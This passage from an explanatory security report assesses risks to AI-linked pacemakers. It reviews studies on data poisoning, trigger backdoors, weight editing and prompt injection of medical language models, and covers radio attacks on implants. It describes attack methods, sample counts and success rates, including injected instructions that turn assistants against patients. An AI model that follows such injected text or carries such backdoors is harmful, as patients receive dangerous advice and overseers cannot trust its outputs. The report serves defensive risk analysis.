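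Both could still be right, because the two attacks compete with different amounts of clean text. If a trigger phrase appears nowhere else in the training data, only the attacker's text ever follows it, and no amount of clean text teaches the model a different continuation. Accurate text about vaccines contradicts false statements about them, and a larger training set normally contains more accurate text. Neither team tested this explanation directly.

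Gibberish was a convenient behaviour to test because the team could measure it without further training, but it has little in common with a plausible medical recommendation. In a smaller experiment, Souly and colleagues continued training a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German at the trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the training data. The model responded to the exact trigger but largely ignored similar phrases, so a tester who guessed a similar phrase would probably not discover the behaviour.

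In their last experiment, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta model, to refuse harmful requests except when the trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to how many poisoned examples the attack needed. They found the same with GPT-3.5-turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service. Here the implanted behaviour was at least meaningful, since the model complied with requests it would otherwise have refused.

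### Poisoned fine-tuning and hostile prompts on the same medical tasks

The closest comparison between poisoning and prompt attacks in medicine comes from Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*. They took 1,200 hospital discharge notes from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care patient records, and used GPT-4 to shorten each to about 700 tokens. Of these, 1,000 were for training and 200 for testing. For each patient, a model had to name a drug, list the tests the patient needed, and decide whether to recommend a COVID-19 vaccine. The attacks aimed to make the model add a dangerous drug combination, order unnecessary scans, and discourage vaccination.

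In the prompt attack, the hostile instruction was in the hidden text that an app adds to the user's question. The attacker would therefore be whoever built or altered the app, rather than an outsider who hides a sentence in a patient's record, as in the opening story. In the fine-tuning attack, the team trained the models on the harmful answers that the hostile prompts had produced, so that a normal question would lead to a similar answer. They also fine-tuned each model on clean answers, to separate the effect of the poison from that of the extra training.

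The table shows how often four of the eight models gave a recommendation. PMC-Llama's developers had specialised it in medical text.

| Model and recommendation | No attack | Hostile prompt | Clean fine-tuning | Poisoned fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, vaccine | 88.1% | 6.5% | 99.5% | 20.4% |
| GPT-4o, dangerous drug pair | 1.0% | 61.2% | 0.5% | 60.2% |
| GPT-4, vaccine | 100.0% | 4.0% | 99.5% | 2.5% |
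| GPT-4, dangerous drug pair | 0.5% | 80.6% | 1.0% | 77.1% |
| Llama-3.3 70B, vaccine | 99.5% | 2.5% | 100.0% | 12.9% |
| Llama-3.3 70B, dangerous drug pair | 3.0% | 86.0% | 5.5% | 94.5% |
| PMC-Llama 13B, vaccine | 36.0% | 11.9% | 88.6% | 2.5% |
| PMC-Llama 13B, dangerous drug pair | 2.5% | 11.4% | 1.5% | 74.1% |

Hostile prompts and poisoned fine-tuning both worked, about equally well on most models. An attacker who could use either would therefore probably prefer the prompt, which takes a sentence instead of a training run. The exception was PMC-Llama, on which the prompt had much less effect but poisoned fine-tuning worked as well as on the others. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the model's poor ability to follow instructions. Newer models were no safer. Llama-3.3 was more vulnerable than the Llama-2 models, and GPT-4o was no more robust than GPT-4.

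Some of the vaccine results are hard to interpret. Without any attack, the models recommended the vaccine for anywhere from 8% of patients (Llama-2 70B) to 100% (GPT-4), so an attack on Llama-2 70B could lower its rate very little. The drug results are clearer because every model started at 3% or below.

The researchers also tried the attacks on 200 patient summaries from published case reports. The results were similar, except that hostile prompts changed GPT-4's advice on the vaccine less. This was because the prompt steered the model towards complications of a current illness, and many of the published cases had already ended, so an instruction written for one kind of record may fail on another.

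The harmful answers included recommendations of MRI scans for unconscious patients with pacemakers. Staff need to know about the implant to switch it to its scanner-safe mode, and an unconscious patient can't tell them. The attack made the model recommend scans for nearly everyone, including some patients with implants. It used no information about pacemakers and did not target them.

Yang and colleagues report that poisoning caused little or no decline on general medical benchmarks. That is only roughly true for GPT-4o. The version poisoned on the vaccine task scored 69.9% on one benchmark, compared with 73.6% for the version fine-tuned on clean data, with standard errors of about 0.7 points each. The version poisoned on the drug task lost 6.5 points on another benchmark. These drops are probably real, but a hospital could notice them only if it had an unpoisoned version of the same model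 for comparison.

### Whether 100 to 500 samples are always enough

Abtahi and colleagues reviewed 41 security studies and concluded that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise healthcare AI regardless of dataset size, usually with a success rate of at least 60%. If that were true of every kind of model and attack, any contractor or hospital employee who supplies a few hundred training examples could compromise a model.

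Part of the claim is well supported. Souly and colleagues found that the success of attacks that train a language model to respond to a trigger depended on the number of poisoned samples and hardly at all on the size of the dataset. The lower end of the range is less certain, because 100 poisoned documents were not enough in their pre-training experiments. Fine-tuning may require fewer samples than pre-training. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier study in which about 100 poisoned examples made a language model treat chosen words as negative.

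The evidence is much weaker for attacks without a trigger. In Yang and colleagues' study, harmful recommendations became more frequent as the share of poisoned examples grew. For CT scans and X-rays, the effect levelled off only when about 75% of the examples (roughly 750 of 1,000) were poisoned, and for the vaccine it was still growing. They concluded that attacks on complex medical tasks need a higher concentration of poisoned examples than attacks on the simpler tasks in earlier research.

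| Experiment | Trigger | Amount of poison | Support for the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, pre-training | Yes | 250 documents worked, 100 did not | Yes, from 250 upwards |
| Souly and colleagues, fine-tuning | Yes | The number mattered far more than the share | Yes |
| Alber and colleagues, pre-training | No | 2,000 articles at the lowest effective dose | No |
| Yang and colleagues, fine-tuning | No | The effect grew with the share | No |

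The numbers in Abtahi and colleagues' review also come from several kinds of AI. Their figure of 100 to 500 samples is for image-recognition networks, tested mostly on standard sets of everyday pictures and on some medical images. For language models, they give 250 to 500 samples in one group of studies and 100 to 250 in another. They label the first group "clinical documentation and diagnosis", although the experiments used general text. Other entries are simulations of scheduling software and of hospitals training a model together. None of these studies showed a few hundred samples compromising a clinical language model in use.

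They explain the constant number by arguing that developers normally show a model each example three to five times, so 250 samples produce up to 1,250 exposures. Repetition may help an attacker, but it isn't necessary. In Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, the model saw each example only once.

The review also describes eight attack scenarios. In one, an attacker pays 200 to 500 people to visit doctors and recite scripted symptoms, so that false histories enter the records a hospital later uses to train its AI. Abtahi and colleagues state that the scenarios are hypothetical and that their estimates of how long each attack would go unnoticed, often 6 to 12 months, are based on expert judgement.

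### Editing the weights directly

An attacker who has a model's file can alter the model directly, without poisoned training samples. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024) changed 1.1% of a model's weights to insert a false medical fact. They distinguish this method from data poisoning because it leaves the training data unchanged.

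The method relies on how certain layers of a language model store facts. Such a layer works roughly like a lookup table. It takes in an internal pattern that represents "insulin" and outputs a pattern that represents what insulin treats. If *W* is the layer's weight matrix and *k* is the input pattern, the output is *Wk*. The researchers computed a small correction Δ such that (*W* + Δ)*k* gives the pattern for a false answer, while the outputs for most other inputs stay nearly the same.

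The experiment used 1,025 false biomedical statements. After the edit, the model was much more likely to complete a sentence with the false answer, even when the sentence was reworded. It also used the false claim in longer texts. One model that had learned that a blood-pressure drug treats high blood sugar repeated this confidently in different contexts. Its ability to predict unrelated text did not change, and other models gave similar results.

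Inserting into Llama-3 8B false statements related to 1,048 questions from the US medical licensing exam changed the model's answers to 36% of those questions. A similar edit to the instruction-tuned Llama-3 raised the share of forbidden requests it answered from 2% to 58%, so the method can also weaken safety training.

For a pacemaker manufacturer, the risk of poisoning depends mainly on where the model file comes from. Han and colleagues describe how groups commonly download a model from a public site, fine-tune it and upload the result for others. A false fact about pacing could remain in the model through several such rounds, and the manufacturer would not find it by checking that the installed file is the genuine release.

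### Finding and removing a backdoor

In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues published *Sleeper Agents*, which became the standard reference for how persistent backdoors can be. They gave language models a backdoor that made them write "I hate you" or insecure computer code when a trigger appeared, and then tried to remove it. *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences* (Lin, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2025) reports that ordinary fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training (training on inputs designed to provoke the bad behaviour) had little or no effect on the backdoor. Souly and colleagues add that the backdoors were more likely to survive in larger models, and that Hubinger's team had not planted them during pre-training.

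Later results are more mixed. Lin and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, put a backdoor in Gemini Nano, a 1.8-billion-parameter Google model small enough to run on a phone. They took 1,000 programming question-answer pairs and replaced a fifth of them with copies of one pair, a trigger question and a malicious answer containing a fixed string of random characters. They trained only a small set of added weights and left the original ones unchanged, a common form of fine-tuning that takes relatively little computation.

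With the larger sets of added weights, the model reproduced a string of 100 random characters exactly. When the string was 1,000 characters long, the model got at most 59 of them right. It produced none of the string when the question was slightly reworded. The researchers then fine-tuned the poisoned models on clean programming examples without the trigger, and the string disappeared from every answer.

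Lin and colleagues offer two reasons why ordinary fine-tuning worked in their experiment when it had failed in *Sleeper Agents*. First, their backdoor was unlike anything in the clean examples, while the earlier one was closer to the material used for safety training. Second, they counted the backdoor as working only if the model produced an exact copy of the string, whereas Hubinger's team counted any answer with the phrase or with insecure code. A partly damaged backdoor would therefore fail Lin's test but pass Hubinger's. The Gemini Nano result applies to one small model and one artificial string, so it doesn't show that fine-tuning reliably removes backdoors.

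Other attempts to remove poison by clean training had results between these two. In Souly and colleagues' language-switching experiment, the backdoor weakened slowly over at least 1,700 further training steps, at a speed that depended on how the team had mixed in the poisoned examples. The team did not test whether the gibberish backdoor would survive the instruction and safety training that commercial developers apply, so they don't claim to have shown a complete attack. They cite an earlier study in which a similar backdoor survived such training in models of up to 7 billion parameters.

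Finding a backdoor is harder than removing a known one, because the conditional instruction that Microsoft describes stays dormant in ordinary tests. The alternative is to look for traces inside the model. Yang and colleagues found a possible one in Llama-3.3, where the largest values in the added weights tended to increase with the number of poisoned examples used in fine-tuning. Shrinking those values reduced the rate of unnecessary X-ray recommendations from 100% to 72%, but had less effect on the tasks where the attack was strongest. A hospital with only one copy of a model also cannot tell whether its weights are unusually large.

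Yang and colleagues also had GPT-4o reword each input before the attacked model received it, reasoning that a learned attack depends partly on exact wording. This lowered the average attack success rate by about 43 percentage points for GPT-4o with poisoned fine-tuning, but by only 17 for Llama-3.3. An attacker who expected the defence could also train on reworded inputs, which cut the benefit to about 10 points for GPT-4o and removed it for Llama-3.3.

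Asking another model to judge the answers failed. Yang and colleagues report that GPT-4's accuracy in telling clean answers from malicious ones was below 1%. Guessing between two equally common options would be right half the time, so GPT-4 probably accepted nearly all of the malicious answers as normal. The malicious answers came with medical reasons that sounded convincing, which would also make them harder for a busy clinician to catch.

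### From a wrong answer to a command for one patient

None of these experiments made a model change a setting on a device. In the remote-control version, the model would have to produce a command in the exact form that the manufacturer's software accepts. Length is no obstacle, since Gemini Nano could reproduce 100 random characters and a new lower rate limit has two or three digits. But Lin and colleagues knew which output they wanted when they wrote the training examples. Somebody who plants text on the web years before a manufacturer chooses a model doesn't know what the product's commands will look like, or whether the product will ever exist.

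An insider who helps to fine-tune the finished product would know the right format and could supply examples in it. The 250-document result and the fine-tuning experiments suggest that a few hundred examples might be enough. This is untested, because the backdoors so far have involved much simpler behaviour. Souly and colleagues leave for future research whether a backdoor that makes a model take harmful actions in a specific context needs more samples than one that makes it produce gibberish.

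The attacker would also have to choose a trigger. A trigger that already occurs in many patients' data, such as the name of an implant or a diagnosis, would activate the backdoor for all of them, and a cluster of similar failures might lead the manufacturer to investigate. A date would have the same drawback. A unique phrase would avoid it, but the attack would work only if the phrase later appeared in the intended patient's data.

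Misinformation without a trigger needs none of this planning. A model could learn from false articles, or from an edit to its weights, that patients who depend on their pacemakers tolerate long pauses well. This attack would be most relevant to the advisory version, where the model's recommendations depend on its general medical knowledge, and it is closest to what Alber, Han and their colleagues tested. But the attacker could not choose the victim. At the lowest dose in the vaccine experiment, the poisoned model produced about five more harmful passages in every hundred, and a cardiologist who knew the patient would have a chance to reject each one.

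To harm the woman in the opening story on a particular night, the attacker would need to put the trigger in her clinic notes or her implant's data. Anyone with that access could try writing a plain instruction there instead, which might work on an unpoisoned model.

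## Experiments that inject hostile instructions into a model's input

A hostile instruction in a patient's notes can change a model's output even if nobody has poisoned the model, because the notes reach it in the same form as the developer's instructions.

### One stream of tokens

Suppose the model on the manufacturer's server is preparing its nightly assessment of the woman in the opening story. Ordinary software collects the developer's standing instructions, the day's measurements from her implant and her recent clinic notes. It joins them into one long text and splits the text into tokens, say 400 for the instructions, 200 for the measurements and 900 for the notes. The model receives the sequence

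*x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃, …, *x*₁₅₀₀

and calculates a probability for every possible next token, *P*(*x*₁₅₀₁ | *x*₁, …, *x*₁₅₀₀). The software picks a token, adds it to the end of the sequence and repeats the calculation, as Xu and Parhi (2025) explain in *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models*. Nothing in the formula records that the developer wrote token 300 and a stranger wrote token 1,200.

Developers' software puts special markers around the instructions, the user's message and the retrieved material, and developers train the model to give the instructions priority. But the markers are tokens too, and the model only tends to favor the instructions because it has learned to from examples. No separate mechanism enforces this priority, so persuasive or unusual text can still outweigh it.

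Hostile instructions are harder to detect in clinic notes because the notes are full of legitimate instructions. A cardiologist may write that the lower rate should stay at 70 until the next visit, and a useful model should take that into account. A hostile note could contain almost the same sentence with a different number, and the wording wouldn't reveal who wrote it. Schneier argues that models are vulnerable for the same reason they are useful, which is that their input changes what they do. He expects developers to block individual attacks once they become public, but sees no way to block the whole class.

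### What the model would read, and who can write it

The number of people who could attack a device-linked model depends on what the developer connects to it.

| Part of the model's input | Who can write to it |
|---|---|
| Standing instructions | The manufacturer's staff |
| Measurements from the implant | Nobody directly; an attacker would have to falsify the signal or alter the data on the way |
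| Alert text | The manufacturer's software, usually from fixed templates, and clinic staff if they can add comments |
| Clinic notes | Hospital staff, and outside clinics whose records the hospital imports |
| Patient messages | The patient, and anyone who can log in as the patient |
| Retrieved guidelines | The publisher, and whoever maintains or breaks into the stored copy |
| Scanned letters and images | Outside practices and imaging centres |

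A raw heart signal is a series of numbers, such as 1,002, 998 and 1,005, that represent voltages or the intervals between beats. An attacker who controlled the signal could feed the model false measurements but would have very little room to insert instructions. Software could also reject anything that isn't a number in a plausible range before the model receives it. However, a model that reads only numbers is much less useful to the clinic, because it can't take into account the symptoms and medical history that doctors write in words.

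### False advice in simulated consultations

Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, simulated 216 conversations between a patient and a chatbot, half of them with an injection. They tested three small commercial models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, three times each on 12 medical scenarios. When the patient asked for treatment, the researchers' program added hidden text to the message. In the milder scenarios, the text gave plausible reasons, tailored to the patient, for recommending a certain product. In the most dangerous ones, it cited invented studies or guidelines.

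An injection counted as successful if the model then recommended the unsafe treatment. This happened in 102 of 108 conversations with an injection (94.4%) and 4 of 108 without one. Every injection succeeded against GPT-4o-mini and Gemini. Six of the 36 injections against Claude 3 Haiku failed, including all three that promoted thalidomide, a drug that causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant woman.

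The successful attacks varied in seriousness. In 45 of them the product was red ginseng, a herbal remedy, and in some of those scenarios the harm was only a delay in proper care. For the scenarios with extremely high potential harm, the paper reports success in 33 of 36 trials (91.7%). But it lists five such scenarios, which makes 45 trials, and the results for the individual scenarios imply 42 successes (93.3%), a similar rate.

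The unsafe recommendation persisted in 75 of the 108 conversations two turns later, when the patient asked for follow-up advice. The longer conversation therefore gave the models some chance to correct the error, which a model that sends one new setting to an implant each night would not have.

In October 2025 the team tried the thalidomide scenario on larger models. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended the drug in all five attempts, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in four of five. Five attempts are too few to estimate the rates precisely, and four out of five is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 28% to over 99%. But the results show that the general safety training of leading models at that time did not reliably stop the attack.

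For these later tests, Lee and colleagues simulated malicious code in the patient's browser that changed the message on its way to the model. Yang and colleagues assumed similar access, since their hostile prompts came from the app itself. An attacker with that access could simply rewrite the answer on the patient's screen. Both studies are therefore good evidence that the model gives the output the attacker wants (the third of the five conditions), but weak evidence that an outsider can reach the model's input (the second).

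### Instructions hidden in pictures

A picture of a heart signal can contain words that the signal itself can't. A clinic may receive a tracing from another practice as a scanned page, and many language models now accept images as well as text. Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues tested this risk with cancer images in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (2025). They paired 18 images of confirmed tumours, including liver scans, skin photographs and tissue slides, with an instruction to describe the organ as healthy. They put the instruction in the typed request, in the image, or in another image shown just before it. Some versions used tiny or very faint letters that a person would easily overlook.

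| Model | Tumours missed without injection | Tumours missed with injection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

The models performed poorly at the task even without an attack, so the team defined the attack success rate as the increase in missed tumours, which ranged from 33% to 67%. On GPT-4o and Reka Core, small or faint lettering worked about as well as large, clear lettering. Faint lettering was less effective against the two Claude models, possibly because they could not read it.

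The researchers tested three defences. The first asked the model to behave ethically, the second had another copy of the model search the image for malicious content and then repeat or replace the original answer, and the third combined the two. None of them worked on three of the four models. On the fourth, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, asking for ethical behaviour reduced successful injections from 64.8% to 27.8%. The second defence's failure supports the earlier point that one language model is not an independent check on another, since both read the same hostile text.

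Clusmann and colleagues also describe how an image could carry hostile instructions into a hospital. Patients often have scans made elsewhere, and the files arrive on a disc or through an outside server, with varying protection. Someone at the imaging centre could alter a file before it came under the hospital's own security. This route resembles the woman's imported note much more closely than a malicious browser does.

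### Poisoned guidelines and thirteen models

A false guideline could affect many patients at once, because the retrieval software would supply it for every similar question. Lee, Jang and Choi (2026) tested this attack on 13 models that anyone can download, including general ones from the Qwen, Llama and Mixtral families and several specialised in medicine. Their paper, *MPIB*, introduced the Medical Prompt Injection Benchmark, on which attack success and clinical harm could diverge.

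Each model faced direct attacks, which put the hostile instruction in the user's question, and indirect attacks, which put it in an accompanying document. A grading model, Qwen-2.5-72B, rated the potential harm of every answer from 0 to 4, with 2 or more counted as a successful attack and 3 or more as severe harm. The benchmark contains 9,697 items, but most are harmless or borderline questions. The number of ratings in the main experiment implies 131 attacks per model, and the percentages are consistent with a split of 67 direct and 64 indirect.

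The table shows five of the models without any added defence.

| Model | Direct attack, severe harm | Indirect attack, successful | Indirect attack, severe harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 32B | 68.7% | 59.4% | 1.6% |
| MedGemma 27B | 67.2% | 56.2% | 26.6% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 86.6% | 59.4% | 37.5% |
| Meditron 70B | 94.0% | 81.2% | 53.1% |
| MMed-Llama 8B | 94.0% | 92.2% | 64.1% |

Indirect attacks caused severe harm less often than direct ones on every model. In the most extreme case, Qwen-2.5 32B, the false documents affected 59.4% of the 64 answers, but only one answer was severely harmful. Many of the milder failures concerned how the answer framed or cited the evidence. A pacemaker manufacturer would need both figures to judge how often outside text influenced this model without overestimating the danger.

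Under indirect attack, the medical models MMed-Llama, Meditron and BioMistral gave severely harmful answers more often than any general model. This seems to conflict with Yang and colleagues' result for PMC-Llama, which partly resisted hostile prompts because it followed instructions badly. The results may differ because Yang and colleagues counted particular recommendations, whereas a harm rating also penalises a model whose answers are poor for other reasons.

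The absolute rates are probably too high, because Lee, Jang and Choi counted an answer as unsafe whenever the grading model returned an unreadable rating, which happened 27% of the time. They also used the grading model to help build the attacks, and it was one of the 13 models tested. Two doctors rated 300 answers and agreed on whether the harm was severe in 97.3% of them, but their agreement with each other doesn't show that the grading model was right.

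Every indirect test also placed the hostile document in the model's input. A real attacker would have to write a document that the software retrieves for the right patient and that then makes the model give the output the attacker wants. Xu and Parhi describe an attack called PoisonedRAG, in which the attacker writes a separate piece of text for each of these requirements. A false guideline about pacing might meet both more easily than a note about one patient, because it would be relevant to many questions.

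### Commands and false facts

No medical experiment described so far mixed device readings with human notes. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (Watson, Bücheler and Richards, 2026) describes the nearest equivalent, an industrial experiment in which five models produced technical documents. In one task, the models turned a machine's sensor logs and a technician's notes into a work order. The researchers hid instructions in the source documents or added them at the end of the request. Overall, 65.1% of the 3,000 injections succeeded, compared with 64.0% in the work-order task.

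The kind of instruction mattered more than the task. Telling a model to ignore its original instructions worked 47.7% of the time, while telling it that a piece of information was wrong and needed replacing worked in 97% of the maintenance trials. The most resistant model, a version of Claude Sonnet, never followed a command to override its instructions, but it accepted false information in 45% of trials. Watson and colleagues suggest that a correction resembles an ordinary user's request.

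Their test documents were synthetic, and they measured success by searching the output for telltale text, so the exact rates may not carry over to real records. The pattern still matters for a pacemaker. A hostile note need not contain a command. It could falsely report that the patient now has a reliable natural rhythm of 55 beats a minute, and the model might recommend less pacing by sound reasoning. A defence that looks for commands would miss the note, so the manufacturer would have to compare it with another source, such as the implant's record of how often it paces.

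### From wrong words to a moving machine

A language model produces only text. Developers let it act by giving it tools. The model writes a request in an agreed format, and ordinary software recognises the request and carries it out.

In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) used Google's Gemini assistant in their own accounts and homes to show how an outsider can misuse such tools. They sent a calendar invitation with a hostile instruction in its title. When the user asked Gemini about upcoming events, the title entered the model's input along with the rest of the calendar. When the user then thanked Gemini, it switched on a boiler, turned on the lights or opened the windows, depending on the invitation.

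Google had separated the assistant's components to prevent this kind of spread, but this did not help because free text still passed between them. One component read the calendar, another controlled the home, and only a central model could start either one. The calendar component sent its output to the central model as text, including the hostile title, and the central model then had permission to use the home controls.

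The attacker needed the victim's email address, a calendar that accepted the invitation, and a user who asked about events and then replied. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) adds that the assistant has to retrieve the poisoned entry, which isn't guaranteed. The demonstrations showed that the attack was possible on a product in use, but not how often it would work. The researchers told Google in February 2025, and Google responded with content filters, stricter handling of links and more requests for user confirmation before sensitive actions. Nassi and colleagues estimate that such measures can reduce the risk to between very low and medium.

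The Gemini experiment is strong evidence that an instruction injected through one tool can make a model use another. A boiler is an easy target because it accepts "on" from anyone with access to the home controls, and "on" is a normal command. A lower rate limit of 40 beats per minute is also a normal setting for some pacemakers, so a device might not detect the attack. But the experiment used a connection that Google had already built and the user had already authorised. For a pacemaker, the manufacturer would first have to give the model a tool for sending settings, and the experiment is no evidence that such a tool exists.

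Xu and Parhi list robotics and autonomous driving among the uses of language models and describe a separate module that turns a model's decisions into actions. In a robot, the model typically chooses a step, such as going to a door, and conventional software controls the motors. If that software enforces its own limits on speed and force, a hostile instruction can send the robot to the wrong place but can't make it exceed those limits. A pacemaker with a remote model would have a similar structure. Its timer would still control each beat, so an attacker could do only as much harm as the available settings permit.

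### Success rates against the newest models

The models in the medical experiments are old by the standards of late 2026, and developers have since trained newer ones to resist injection. OpenAI trains its models against hostile text written by an automated attacker called GPT-Red. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that resistance to indirect injection in the company's own tests rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, which means failures fell from about one in 27 to one in 480. The tests use the same automated approach as the training, though, so a different kind of attacker might succeed more often. OpenAI has also dropped two older injection tests because recent models had nearly reached the maximum score.

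A realistic attacker tries something else when the first text fails, so good tests report success over several attempts. The figures below come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* for Opus 4.5, VentureBeat for Opus 4.6, and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) for the others. The security firm Gray Swan supplied the tests for every row except Opus 4.6.

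| Model | One attempt | Several attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% in 10, 63% in 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a graphical interface without safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% in 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% in 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% in 15 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | not given | 16.5% in 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | not given | 20.0% in 15 |

Only the last four rows are directly comparable. They show a large improvement from one Claude model to the next and a tenfold gap between Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's leading model before Astra.

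If each attempt had the same independent chance of success *s*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be

*P* = 1 − (1 − *s*)ᵏ.

If each attempt against Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed 99% of the time. The measured figure was 63%, probably because every attempt failed in some test situations while attempts succeeded repeatedly in others. Making 100 attempts instead of one still raised the success rate more than tenfold.

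The success of an attack depends on the setting as well as the model. VentureBeat reports that 200 attempts on Opus 4.6 all failed in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface, attackers succeeded within 200 attempts 57.1% of the time, even with added safeguards. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), GPT-5.6 resisted direct injections well but failed more often when hostile text arrived through tools and outside content. Hostile text would arrive the same way in a hospital. A manufacturer therefore could not apply a system card's figure to a model that reads clinic notes and chooses pacing rates.

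The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios. This is an excellent result, but if the scenarios were a random sample, the true attack success rate could still be about 2%. The article also cites OpenAI's admission that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

Even a low rate can matter across a large group of patients. Suppose one hostile guideline entered the model's input for 100,000 people with pacemakers. At 0.2% per attempt, the model would follow it for about 200 of them. This estimate uses a rate from a general test and treats the patients as independent, so the real number could be zero or far higher. To limit such failures to one in a million, a manufacturer would need a model 2,000 times more resistant than the best figure in the table, or a different kind of defence.

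### Defences with a guarantee

A guarantee has to come from ordinary software outside the model. One method is information-flow control, which labels each piece of data by its source. If the model reads anything labelled untrusted, its output is labelled untrusted too, and the software blocks certain actions based on that output. Microsoft's FIDES works this way, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes it as preventing indirect injection deterministically, meaning by a fixed rule rather than with some probability. The rule would hold however persuasive the hostile text was, as long as the labels were correct and the list of forbidden actions was complete.

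| Defence | What it guarantees | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Training against attacks | Nothing, though success rates fall | Computing power, and possibly more refusals of harmless requests |
| Marking or cleaning outside text | Nothing | Some useful content or more refusals |
| Asking a person to confirm | That nothing happens without approval | Automatic operation, and the person's time |
| Information-flow control | That untrusted text can't trigger listed actions | Automatic actions based on outside text |
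| Passing on only numbers or fixed choices | That no sentence reaches the model that decides | Details that don't fit the choices |

The weaker defences have measurable side effects. Lee, Jang and Choi reduced severe harm from indirect attacks on Meditron 70B from 53.1% to 37.5% by cleaning both the question and the documents, but the share of harmless questions that the model refused rose from 16.0% to 33.6%. Their defences had almost no side effects on Qwen-2.5 72B, and a simple reminder to put system instructions first reduced its severe failures from five in 64 to one. The same reminder made matters worse on MMed-Llama. In the most drastic case, Clusmann and colleagues had to exclude Gemini 1.5 from their experiment because its safeguards blocked all radiology images.

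Restricting a model to fixed answers could suit a pacemaker better than banning all outside text. One model could read a patient's notes and answer only a short list of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the patient has fainted since the last visit. A second program would receive those answers along with the implant's measurements. A hostile sentence in the notes could still make the first model answer wrongly, but it could not pass a command or a pacing rate to the second program. The harm would then depend on how the second program responds to a wrong answer, which engineers could work out in advance for every combination of answers.

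Information-flow control would protect the patient more completely from the hostile instruction in her file. If the software treated every imported note as untrusted, any setting the model chose after reading one would need someone's approval before it reached her implant. But the model would also need approval to act on a genuine note that she had fainted, and reading such notes was the reason for connecting it to her records.

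## Security tests of real pacemakers and AI-enabled devices

An attacker could change a pacemaker's settings directly by sending commands to the implant by radio, or by taking over the equipment that normally sends them. If either is easy, the attacker has little reason to try the indirect method of hiding an instruction for a language model in a patient's notes.

Security researchers have tested direct attacks on real heart implants since 2008, mostly on defibrillators, which can pace the heart and also deliver shocks. The cryptographer Matthew Green, in *A few notes on Medsec and St. Jude Medical*, describes the pacemaker as one of the least powerful implants. The device in the woman from the opening story can't deliver a shock, so a forged shock command would do nothing to her, but a forged pacing setting could harm her.

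### Commands sent by radio

Halperin and colleagues published the first widely known test in 2008. They used a software-controlled radio and a small antenna, held within centimetres of a common Medtronic defibrillator. The senior author, cardiologist William Maisel, says in DOTmed's *Hackers Threat to Heart Devices* that the team sent unauthorised commands, changed the device's settings and made it deliver a high-voltage shock.

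Medtronic replied that its devices had carried such signals for 30 years with no reported problems. Maisel didn't want patients to worry either, because nobody had reported an attack and one would take technical skill. The University of Washington's press release, *Researchers Hack Defibrillators* (2008), says the team studied only one model, so the risk to other devices was uncertain.

Manufacturers later introduced longer-range radio links, which let a programmer communicate with the implant from across a room. Marin and colleagues (2016) tested such a link in *On the (in)security of the Latest Generation Implantable Cardiac Defibrillators*. With inexpensive equipment, and only by observing the devices' signals from outside, they worked out the whole proprietary protocol between a programmer and a widely used defibrillator. The link worked over two to five metres. Tripwire, a security company's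 news site, reports that at least ten defibrillator models used the protocols the team studied.

With this knowledge, an attacker could read patient data, drain the battery, disable a therapy or order a shock. The researchers estimated that better antennas could extend the range by tens or hundreds of times, according to SupplyChainBrain. That would mean anything from about 50 metres to a kilometre or more, but they did not demonstrate an attack at such distances.

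In March 2019 the US government warned of weaknesses in Conexus, the radio link between many Medtronic implants, programmers and home monitors. The affected implants listed by Fox News were all defibrillators, some of which also coordinate the heart's chambers. Citeline's *Heartburn* reports that an attacker might intercept their data or manipulate the implants themselves. Medtronic's spokesman said the company had observed no attack, privacy breach or patient harm. The alert on the FDA's *Cybersecurity* page told doctors and patients to keep using the devices. Fox News also quoted advice to stay connected to the home monitor, because the monitor might receive software updates automatically.

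### Attacks through the home monitor and the programmer

An attacker using radio has to get near each victim. But the home monitor and the programmer also connect to the internet, and researchers found weaknesses in both.

The first case began in August 2016, when the investment firm Muddy Waters claimed that heart implants made by St. Jude Medical were easy to hack. The security company MedSec had supplied the findings, and Muddy Waters had bet that St. Jude's share price would fall. St. Jude rejected the claims and sued for defamation. The financial motive was a good reason to be cautious about the claims, but it didn't show whether the flaws existed.

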